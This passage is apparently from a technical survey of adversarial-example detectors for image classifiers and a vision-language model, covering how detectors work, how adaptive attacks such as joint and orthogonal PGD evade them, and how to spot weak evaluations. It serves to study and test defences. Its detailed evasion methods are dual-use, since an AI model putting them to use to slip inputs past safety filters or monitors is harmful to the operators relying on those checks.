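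Relabelling raised the ResNet-20's accuracy on attacked images from 4.9% to 44.2%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary networks are more robust than people think, but the evidence is weak because AutoPGD attacked only the network's final output. An attack that also fooled the middle layers might remove most of the gain.

### Where a perturbation grows

Both methods rely on attacks disturbing some layers more than others. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this by comparing clean images with attacked versions of them. If z_k(x) is the list of D_k features at layer k, the change at that layer and its growth at the next step are

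$$d_k=\frac{\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator of A_k to avoid division by zero. Suppose the change is 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.090 and 0.099 at five successive layers. The growth factors are 2, 1.5, 30 and 1.1, and the largest makes up 87% of their sum. The paper's central assumption is that attacks typically look like this. At least one factor exceeds its normal range, and a few factors account for most of the total.

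To define the normal range, Yun and colleagues applied random crops, horizontal flips and noise to clean images, and set each step's limit at three standard deviations above the average. Across four networks on each of three datasets, an average of 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest factor made up 70% of the total for attacks. They don't report this share for harmless changes, so we can't tell whether those are less concentrated.

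The largest growth occurred in different parts of the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. On CIFAR-10, it was usually in the final step, from the last features to the logits. On CIFAR-100, and in ResNets on ImageNet, it was between the last two blocks of layers. In VGG networks, an older convolutional design, it was in the first block on ImageNet. A detector that checked only one fixed layer would therefore miss many attacks.

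The attacks in this experiment were not designed to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about it might avoid large jumps. In the example above, the change grows 99-fold overall, and four steps of about 3.15-fold each would produce the same growth.

### Recovering one layer from another

A deployed detector does not have the clean original image, so it cannot calculate these growth factors. Yun and colleagues therefore use two scores that need only the suspicious image.

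Recovery Testing (RT) applies reconstruction error inside the network. For each of n earlier layers, a small network R_k learns from clean images to reconstruct that layer's features from those of the last layer before the logits, z_L. The error at layer k is

$$e_k(x)=\|z_k(x)-R_k(z_L(x))\|_2^2$$

If an attacked cat has final features typical of a dog, R_k should produce earlier features typical of a dog, while the actual earlier features may still be those of a cat. The score combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they fall across layers:

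$$\mathrm{RT}(x)=\big(\log n-H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\big)\cdot\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

H is the entropy, which is largest when all the errors are equal. With three layers and errors of 1, 1 and 7, the first factor is 1.06, the second is 1.10, and the score is 1.17. With errors of 3, 3 and 3, the average error is the same, but the first factor is zero, so the score is too. An attacker can therefore lower RT by reducing the errors or by making them more equal across layers.

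RT can't test the logits, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. This is a serious gap, since the logits are where the CIFAR-10 networks usually showed the largest growth. Logit-layer Testing (LT) covers it by slightly altering the image. It uses up to six learned transformations W_g, which start by leaving the image unchanged. Training on clean images then finds alterations that change the internal features but barely affect the prediction. For each alteration, the score is

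$$\mathrm{LT}_g(x)=\log\frac{H(p(x))\;\|o_{\hat y}-p(W_g x)\|_2^2}{\Delta z_g(x)}$$

where p gives the class probabilities, o_ŷ is a vector with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, and Δz_g is the average squared change in the features. LT averages this over the alterations, with small constants to keep the logarithms finite. A confident clean image might have an entropy of 0.05, a prediction change of 0.01 and a feature change of 2, which gives −8.3. An attacked image near a class boundary might have 0.5, 0.4 and 2, which gives −2.3.

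The combined score, RLT, converts RT and LT to their ranks among clean images, then to the matching points on a standard bell curve, and adds the squares of the two results. An image at the 99th percentile for RT and the 50th for LT gets 2.33² + 0² = 5.4. If the two scores were independent on clean images, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate would be about 6.0, so this image would pass. Because of the squaring, unusually low scores also raise RLT. An attacker who pushes RT down to the 0.5th percentile gets 6.6 from that score alone and is flagged.

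### Results with and without a defence-aware attacker

The table gives AUROC for attacks not designed to evade the detector, for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. BEYOND, a 2024 detector, checks altered copies of the input with a large model trained without labels.

| Attack | RT | LT | RLT | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | over 0.999 | 0.996 | over 0.999 | 0.992 |
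| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.993 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, PGD | over 0.999 | 0.979 | over 0.999 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.955 |

On CIFAR-100, RLT averaged between 0.97 and 0.99 on four convolutional networks. It adds about 1.5 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 has, while BEYOND adds about 12 times as many. Combining the scores doesn't always help, as the Carlini-Wagner row shows.

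One of these results conflicts with another in the same paper. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, RLT caught 88.9% of AutoAttack examples at a 5% false positive rate and only 93.9% at 50%. A detector with those rates can't have an AUROC above 0.97, so the two tests must have differed in some setting.

To test an attack designed to evade the detector, Yun and colleagues used PGD to optimise a sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and lowering RLT, with a weight λ on the second. They used a smooth approximation to get gradients through the ranking step. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a 5% false positive rate, between 77% and 79% of images that the network had labelled correctly ended up both misclassified and undetected. The attack was most effective at every threshold with λ = 1, the largest weight they tried, so a larger weight might be more effective.

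They also ran Orthogonal-PGD, which adjusts each step so that progress towards one goal does not undo progress towards the other. The undetected rate was 66% for RLT and 86% for BEYOND, while sensitivity-inconsistency and dense-layer detectors missed every attack. When the defence and the attack used only RT or only LT, the undetected rate was about 83%, so combining RT and LT makes detection harder to evade.

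Yun and colleagues suggest one reason why. On successful PGD examples, the direction that increases the classifier's error and the direction that lowers RT were strongly opposed, with a median cosine of −0.76, but the attack that produced these examples ignored RT. On clean images, where an attack begins, the median was only −0.03. The conflict may therefore be specific to the points ordinary PGD reaches, which a defence-aware attack can avoid.

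With an adversarially trained classifier, the undetected rate under the combined PGD attack was below 7%. SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, succeeded undetected in only 2.4% of attempts. It queried the classifier but not the detector, so this result is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker trying to evade both.

### What the accuracy bound guarantees

Yun and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the whole system. Let C be the share of clean images that the system labels correctly without flagging, and R the share of attacked images that it either labels correctly or flags. If a fraction p of all inputs are attacks, then

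$$(1-p)\,C+p\,R\ \ge\ C\cdot R$$

This holds for every p, so the operator doesn't need to know how common attacks are. But the left side is a weighted average of C and R, so it can't be less than the smaller of the two. That simpler bound is always at least as good as the product, and it can lead to a different choice of threshold, as the paper's FGSM results show:

| False positive rate | C | R | C × R | Smaller of C and R |
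|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 82.3% | 84.6% |

The paper chooses the largest product, which gives a false positive rate of 10%. Choosing the best worst case instead lowers the rate to 5%, which keeps about four percentage points more of the clean images.

Neither bound protects against a new attack, because R is measured on one particular attack. Under the combined PGD attack, R would be roughly 21% at a 5% false positive rate, and the guarantee would fall to about the same level.

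C can also change without any attack. A threshold set for 5% false positives on ordinary CIFAR-10 images flagged 35% of images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on similarly altered clean images brought both rates back to about 5%, but the operator has to know that the inputs have changed.

### Squeezing the input

LT learns its alterations, but a fixed filter can serve the same purpose. In feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, the defender removes detail that the classifier shouldn't need. One filter reduces the number of colour levels, for example from 256 to 32. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector compares the class probabilities p before and after each filter s, and keeps the largest difference:

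$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\max_s\|p(x)-p(s(x))\|_1$$

Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets probabilities of (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) for cat, dog and truck. After colour reduction, the probabilities are (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), and the differences from the original add up to 0.45 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.90. After smoothing, they are (0.70, 0.22, 0.08), and the differences add up to 0.60 + 0.63 + 0.03 = 1.26. The score is the larger sum, 1.26, so the photograph would be flagged at a threshold of 1.1, but it would not have been flagged using colour reduction alone.

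MagNet's divergence check makes a similar comparison with an autoencoder's copy of the image, and the Deflection detector's cycle-consistency check compares only the labels. All three checks assume that altering the image weakens the perturbation's effect. But a strong attack can make the wrong label more stable than a clean image's correct one, as with the earlier test of stability under dropout. If an adversarial image's probabilities are (0.00, 1.00, 0.00) before smoothing and (0.01, 0.99, 0.00) after it, the score is only 0.02, while a clean image whose top probability falls from 0.80 to 0.65 scores 0.30.

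Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, found this reversal when they tested feature squeezing on ImageNet. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.92 against PGD with a budget of 1/255, but only 0.24 at 8/255. None of these attacks took the filters into account. Warren He and colleagues had shown in 2017 that an attacker who accounted for them could succeed with small perturbations.

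### Adding noise

Roth and colleagues' 2019 noise test, from *The Odds are Odd*, replaces the filter with random noise η. It measures how much another class z gains on the predicted class y in the logits f:

$$g_z(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[\big(f_z-f_y\big)(x+\eta)-\big(f_z-f_y\big)(x)\Big]$$

Some gain is normal, so the test subtracts the average gain for clean images with the same predicted class and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the input if the result is too large for any class z. For example, an attacked image of a cat might have logits of 9 for dog and 3 for cat. With noise, they average 7 and 5, so cat gains 4 relative to dog. If cat usually gains 1 on clean images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.8, this gain is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. The class that gains most is also a good guess at the true label, and Roth and colleagues used it to correct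 many predictions.

The test works against ordinary attacks because they search for any perturbation that changes the label, without controlling how the logits respond to noise. Hosseini and colleagues' attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* imitates clean logits, and it cut the test's true positive rate from 99% to about 2%. The false positive rate was 5%, so the test then flagged attacked images less than half as often as clean ones.

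Hosseini and colleagues then retrained their own version of the detector on the new attack, but an attacker who targeted the retrained detector evaded it too. Repeated retraining didn't make the detector robust, and the team concluded that logit statistics can't reliably expose adversarial examples.

### Asking a second model

Instead of altering the image, a defender can show it to a different model. Han and colleagues call their version the Prediction Inconsistency Detector. The main classifier gives a label y, and the detector checks how much probability an auxiliary model g gives to the same label:

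$$I(x)=1-g_y(x)$$

The detector flags an image when g_y is low, which happens when a perturbation made for the main classifier doesn't transfer to the auxiliary model. If the perturbation also makes the auxiliary model choose the same wrong label, g_y is high and the detector misses the attack. The detector therefore needs two models that agree on clean images but have different weaknesses.

Han and colleagues showed this with attacks that made VGG19, a convolutional network, label other objects "airplane". An ordinary ResNet-34, also a convolutional network, gave "airplane" a high probability too. An adversarially trained ResNet-34 and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, gave it a low probability. Han and colleagues chose a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, as their auxiliary model. The table gives AUROC averaged over ten attack settings, and for PGD and a joint attack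 with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and main classifier | Average, fixed attacks | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.581 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.860 |

The detector keeps its performance on adversarially trained classifiers, where feature squeezing averaged only 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet. This is partly because it uses the main classifier's label and ignores its confidence, which adversarial training tends to lower. Suppose such a classifier gives a clean cat image probabilities of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) for cat, dog and truck, while the transformer gives (0.99, 0.01, 0.00). The absolute differences add up to 1.08, which looks suspicious, but I is only 0.01. When Han and colleagues used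 the summed difference as the score, the average AUROC for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.79.

The joint attack pushes both models towards the same wrong label, so the attacker no longer has to rely on adversarial examples transferring between them. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector did only slightly better than chance against this attack. Adversarial training helped because the attacker then had to fool both the transformer and a classifier that resists perturbations. Han and colleagues weighted the two models equally, and a different balance might make the attack stronger.

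The tests also used images that the main classifier labelled correctly. In practice, the two models will sometimes disagree about clean images because one is wrong, and the detector will flag many of those images. Rejecting a wrong label may be useful, but it still adds to the false alarms. An operator who has the computing power to run a large transformer on every image should also consider using it as the main classifier.

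### Sparse features in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes an answer, so it has no single class label for a detector to check. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) presents SAEgis, which examines the model's internal features instead. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. SAEgis uses 32,768 features, with 64 active for each image token (the model's internal unit for a piece of the image). The tests used Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

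Despite the autoencoder, the detector doesn't use reconstruction error, which hardly differed between clean and attacked images. It looks at which features are active. To find the relevant ones, the researchers score each feature i on clean and attacked images, where a_{i,t} is its activation at token t:

$$\mathrm{score}_i(x)=\max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\big(1+\text{number of tokens where } a_{i,t}(x)>0\big)$$

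A feature's score is high if it responds strongly or in many parts of the image. The researchers subtract each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked images and keep the 256 features with the largest differences. For a new image, the detector counts how many of these features are active at each token and averages the counts. The full version does this at three places (the first vision layer, a later vision layer and the projection that passes visual information to the language model) and averages the results.

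This version caught 97% of attacks on average, with 98% precision, when feature selection and testing used the same attack and kind of image. The next test used one attack, SSA-CWA, to select features and a newer one, M-Attack, to measure detection. The table gives the share of attacks caught on three image collections. The dense baseline compares the model's ordinary activations with their averages on clean and attacked images.

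| Method | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, first vision layer | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, projection | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, average of three places | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Dense baseline, three places | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The researchers suggest that different attacks leave similar fine textures, which early layers register, but change the overall content in different ways. Results for a third attack, FOA-Attack, were almost the same. This adds little evidence that the findings generalize, because M-Attack and FOA-Attack activate nearly identical features in the first vision layer.

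The dense baseline did about as well here, so sparse features aren't necessary for recognising a new attack. They helped when the kind of image changed, with F1 averaging 94% for SAEgis and 82% for the baseline. False alarms could still rise far above the 2% target. With features chosen on medical images and tested on the general photographs of NIPS17, SAEgis caught all 100 FOA-Attack examples, but its precision of 82% implies that it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images.

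The paper reports no test against attacks designed to evade the detector. All three attacks it used were designed only to fool vision-language models. The researchers plan to release their sparse autoencoders, which would let an attacker calculate how each pixel affects the features. The attacker wouldn't know exactly which 256 features the defender had chosen, but could use the same selection method on other images. The two sets would probably overlap, since many of the features the researchers selected were the same across all three image collections.

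## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

The published results for SAEgis, like those for many earlier detectors, cover only attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attacker who learns that a detector exists will look for images that fool both the detector and the classifier, so a tester has to look for them too. Testers usually work up to this in stages, giving the attacker more knowledge each time.

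### Three stages

In the first stage, the tester runs fixed attacks such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner against the classifier alone, then counts how many of those images the detector flags. A pass shows only that the detector detects the traces of those attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this test a bare minimum in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They add that Carlini and Wagner used such a test in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even this. They also report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making that purpose explicit and discourage others from citing the 2017 paper in support of such tests.

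In the second stage, the tester trains a substitute classifier and detector of the same design on different data, attacks the substitute, and runs the resulting adversarial examples on the real system. If the real system withstands them, attacks on this substitute do not transfer, but attacks on a closer substitute might. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that two networks trained from different random starting points can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so this stage can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

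In the third stage, the attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector and searches for an image that fools both. If the search succeeds, the detector has failed. If the search fails, either the detector is good or the search is poor, and we cannot tell which from the result alone.

Carlini and Wagner ran the joint attack before the transfer attack, because an attacker without the weights should never do better than one who has them. All three stages are still worth running, because a transfer attack that beats the joint attack reveals a fault in the joint attack.

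Athalye, Carlini and Wagner set two further rules in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Testers must design an adaptive attack after the defence has been completely specified, and design a new one if the defence then changes. They should also score each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fail on 40% of images but only 10% resist both, robust accuracy is at most 10%, not 40%.

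### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed against a strong attack that was not adapted to the detector. None withstood an attacker who knew the detector's design and weights. Fooling an undefended MNIST network took an average L2 change of 2.05.

| What the detector uses | Fixed Carlini-Wagner attack | Attacker who knows the detector |
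|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | All succeeded, distance 2.26 |
| A separate network trained on attacks | Caught 98% on MNIST | All succeeded, distance 2.31 |
| A network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Evaded, distance up from 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Density of last-layer features | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
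| Stability under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeeded, distance 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Evaded, no extra distance |
| Principal components of the pixels | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| A classifier limited to a few principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
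| Principal components of inner layers | First check caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |

Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies most. The detector that used them on pixels relied on a quirk of MNIST, which is that the border of a clean digit is almost always black. Standard attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

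The dropout detector did best. On CIFAR-10 the attacker had to change the image about five times as much, although people still could not see the change. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack. They traced the failure to their own objective, whose parts varied so much in size that no setting could balance them. A new objective raised the attack's success rate to 98%. A designer who had stopped after the first attack could have honestly but wrongly reported that the detector was fairly strong.

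### Weak attacks by informed testers

Almost no defence papers in 2017 included an attack on the defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found a stronger attack on every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. Five of the defences detect attacks, one of them in two versions.

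| Detector | Designers' own result | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test on logits, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% of attacks detected | All fooled the classifier, none detected |
| Generative classifier that rejects unusual class probabilities, CIFAR-10 | Some accuracy left even at a budget of 25/255 | All succeeded |
| Speech detector | Attack with no budget limit sometimes failed | All succeeded |
| Classifier plus one adversarially trained detector per class, CIFAR-10 | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
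| The same detectors used as the classifier | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |
| Stability under noise plus closeness to a class boundary, CIFAR-10 | Attacks succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time, depending on the loss | Accuracy 0%, none detected |

The detectors trained for each class were tested with an attack that looked sensible but was poorly targeted. Once it had fooled the classifier, it raised the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class decides whether the image passes, so most of the effort was wasted. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time and raised only that detector's score. They had expected this defence to survive, and it partly did. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they doubt that a better attack would lower it much further.

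The speech detector transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Evading it took a median change of 46 units instead of 41, on a scale of 65,536.

### Why two goals can make a detector look strong

A joint attack usually minimises the sum of a classifier term and a detector term, with the detector term weighted by λ. The classifier mislabels an image if the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class is below zero, and the detector passes the image if its score is below the threshold.

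| Version | True class's lead | Detector's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −4.0 | Correct label, passes |
| B | −0.2 | −0.3 | Wrong label, passes |
| C | −3.0 | 2.0 | Wrong label, flagged |

Only B evades the system. With λ = 1, the sums for A, B and C are −3.5, −0.5 and −1.0, so the attack chooses A, which has the lowest. With λ = 0.1, the sums are 0.10, −0.23 and −2.80, so it chooses C. The attack never chooses B, because B's sum is lower than A's only if λ is below 0.19 and lower than C's only if λ is above 1.22. A tester could therefore try every weight and wrongly conclude that nothing evades the detector.

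Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this problem perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Version A uses up the budget on a detector that the image already evades. To avoid this, their attack works at each step only on a goal that the image has not yet met.

The two goals can also conflict, with each step towards one undoing progress towards the other. The orthogonal version of the attack removes the part of each step that would change the other score. Nothing would remain if the two directions were exactly opposed, but in an image with 3,072 values, some of the step usually does. For instance, Yun and colleagues measured a median cosine of −0.76 between the two directions on successful PGD examples, which leaves about 65% of the step's length.

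### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The sensitivity-inconsistency detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that sees a transformed version of the image. Its designers expected adversarial examples to lie near sharply curved class boundaries, where the two networks would disagree.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second classifier to tell clean from attacked images by their activations in the network's dense layers.
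- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the network during training that attract attacks, then looks for the activations those patterns cause.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages.

The table gives undetected rates for randomly chosen target classes, using the better of the paper's two attacks. The false positive rate is 5% except in the last column.

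| Detector | Designers' figure, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

Most of these attacks would have gone undetected even if the detectors had been set to reject half of all clean images. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues tested a simplified version of that detector that they built themselves. For the other three, they used the designers' own code and trained models.

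Removing the conflicting part of each step can weaken the attack. Against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the simpler version, which only switches between goals. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new detectors without thinking about how each one works.

One response is to train the detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. This extends adversarial training from the classifier to the detector and, as with a classifier, the detector may learn to resist only the attack used in training.

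### Signs of a weak test

A reader can often spot a weak test without running a new attack.

| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The search is failing, because a successful image must exist |
| Black-box or random attacks beat white-box ones | The gradients mislead the attack |
| More steps still raise the success rate | The tester stopped too early |
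| Part of the detector is not differentiable | The attack may have no information on how to evade that part |
| The attack's objective leaves out one of the checks | Nobody has properly tested that check |
| Knowing about the defence hardly helps the attack | The attack uses its knowledge badly |

The first sign applies to detectors as well as classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a cat with a clean photograph of a dog. A detector with a 5% false positive rate passes about 95% of clean photographs, so the attacker only has to pick one that passes. This is why Tramèr and colleagues were confident of finding a fault in the speech detector's evaluation before they ran any experiments.

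The generative classifier shows why tests should include random attacks. PGD had little success against it, but a few thousand random changes per image brought its accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The classifier makes random choices and mislabelled clean digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack works.

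The number of steps in an attack can strongly affect a defence's measured accuracy. One of the thirteen defences is a group of networks that vote on the label. Its designers ran an attack with ten steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Further steps made no difference, but restarts and a different kind of attack eventually reduced accuracy to zero. An attack that has stopped improving may therefore still be much weaker than the best one.

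Counts, rounding and yes-or-no comparisons, such as the Deflection detector's local-best check, are not differentiable. Testers often replace them with a smooth function when calculating gradients, but this works only if the function closely follows the original. CC-PGD, the Deflection designers' own attack, also shows the fifth sign, since it has no term for the local-best check.

An example of the last sign is a defence that blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its accuracy was 63% against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against the designers' own attack, which accounted for it. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 44%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence.

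Unexpectedly large differences between similar attacks are another clue that an attack was implemented incorrectly. In tests of the detector that measures closeness to a boundary, changing the loss function raised PGD's success rate from 8.5% to 32%, where a change of a few percentage points would be normal. The difference arose because the designers' version of PGD was missing an operation.

Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of inspection into six automatic indicators and used them to find and fix faulty evaluations in a study of more than 15 models. Even so, Carlini and colleagues say a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their own checklist.

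### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers more often include attacks on their own detectors, but the old problems remain. *USAD* (2026), which compares a set of suspicious images with a set of clean ones, gives the attacker full access to both classifier and detector. The attack adds together the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector, with no adjustable weight between them. The paper takes its attack from earlier work on a different detector, a practice that Tramèr and colleagues had criticised. If this attack failed, that would be weak evidence for the detector, because an attack that weighted the goals differently might succeed.

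*GraphRectify* runs four attacks that all take the detector into account, and it compares methods fairly by using the same images and random starting points for each. But all four attacks follow gradients within the same 8/255 budget, and the detector trains on PGD examples with that budget. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several near-identical attacks adds little, and that testing on the attack used in training tends to make a defence look stronger than it is. The paper describes its strongest-looking attack, which takes 100 steps, as only similar to the one in the standard AutoAttack collection.

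*Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each competing detector through that detector's own score. At a 5% false positive rate, attackers evaded the competing detectors, which use confidence or features, far more often than the paper's own. This comparison is better than one that reuses a single attack for all detectors, although designers still have more reason to perfect attacks on rival detectors than on their own. On the same images and target classes, a version of the paper's detector without the "signature" in its title had a higher AUROC under attack, which counts against that part of the design.

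Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automatic tool could replace an attack designed by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can do this work. For each published defence, a model must produce 1,000 altered images, and the benchmark plots the accuracy each defence retains. The most effective approach tested was to have the model write a standard attack in code, run it and improve it repeatedly. If language models become good at this, designers could run many independent attacks on a new detector before publishing it, but attackers could use the same models.

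### Attackers who lack the weights

Few real attackers can read a system's weights, and a detector that fails the third stage might still stop those who can't. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence against a particular real attacker needs a different test from a defence that claims worst-case robustness, and they say attack papers should respect the limits a defence states. But they do not allow the defender to assume that the design stays secret. Anything the defence does keep secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs.

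In Carlini and Wagner's transfer tests, hiding the network's weights hindered the attacker more than adding a detector did. They split the MNIST training data evenly between attacker and defender. Against a network with no detector, attacks built on a substitute network succeeded 98% of the time with an average L2 change of 5.1. Against a network with an extra "adversarial" class as its detector, they also succeeded 98% of the time, with a change of 5.3. An attacker who had the undefended network's weights needed a change of only 2.05. Hiding the weights therefore made the change about two and a half times as large, while the detector added only 4%.

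Other detectors gave similar results. For the one that reads inner layers, 84% of attacks on a substitute detector transferred when the attacker knew the classifier, and 98% did when the attacker made the change to the input a further 28% larger. Against the density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with the defender's data. But far fewer attacks escaped the 2019 capsule detector when the attacker had to use a substitute. Carlini and Wagner strengthened some of their examples so that they would transfer, which may explain part of the difference.

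An attacker can also do without a substitute by submitting images and observing the answers. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that sees only the final label often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. A strict query limit should therefore help. With 1,000 queries to the classifier and none to the detector, the SimBA attack evaded Yun and colleagues' system in only 2.4% of attempts. But a real service also reveals the detector's verdict each time it rejects an image. Even at a 2.4% success rate, an attacker with 100 banned pictures would have a 91% chance of getting at least one past the filter if attempts on different images were independent.

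An operator could watch for accounts that trigger many flags, which would make repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. But at a 5% false positive rate, an honest user who uploads 1,000 images triggers about 50 flags, so the operator would have to look for accounts flagged at a rate well above 5%.

An attack takes little computing once someone has designed it. Bryniarski and colleagues ran theirs on a single graphics card in a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet. The expert's work takes longer. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Keeping a detector private may give some protection, because an attacker would have to rebuild it, but a designer who publishes the code, as researchers should, gives up that protection.

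The best evidence for security against outsiders comes from studies of classifiers without detectors. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but acknowledges real progress against black-box ones. In *RobustBlack* (2024), eleven black-box attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 between 9% and almost 100% of the time, while nine of them fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 1% to 4% of the time. A designer who claims that a detector stops realistic attackers should therefore run the same black-box attacks with the detector on and off, let the attacker see which images it rejects, and state how many queries the attacker may make.

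## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Refuting a detector with a better attack takes an expert's time, so an inflated claim can stand until an expert builds that attack. Readers can check the claim much faster with a theorem that Tramèr proved in 2022, which converts any robust detector into a robust classifier for perturbations half as large. They can then compare the implied classifier's robustness with the best results for robust classifiers, which researchers have tested for longer and more strictly.

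Defences A and B are invented examples for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier whose designers claim 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and its designers claim 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the claim for A, because the best classifiers trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255 in 2021. The claim for B is harder to judge because detectors have no long-standing baseline. According to the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for the defences' running time.

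### Building a classifier from a detector

A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. The new classifier never rejects. It handles a possibly attacked input x̂ as follows:

- It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector gives a label, returns that label.
- If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
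- If the search finds nothing, it returns a random label.

The classifier is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector, because it copies every label the detector gives. By the theorem, its robust error at ε/2 is also no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at ε.

To prove this, suppose that the classifier mislabels an input x̂ that lies within ε/2 of a clean image x. This can happen in three ways:

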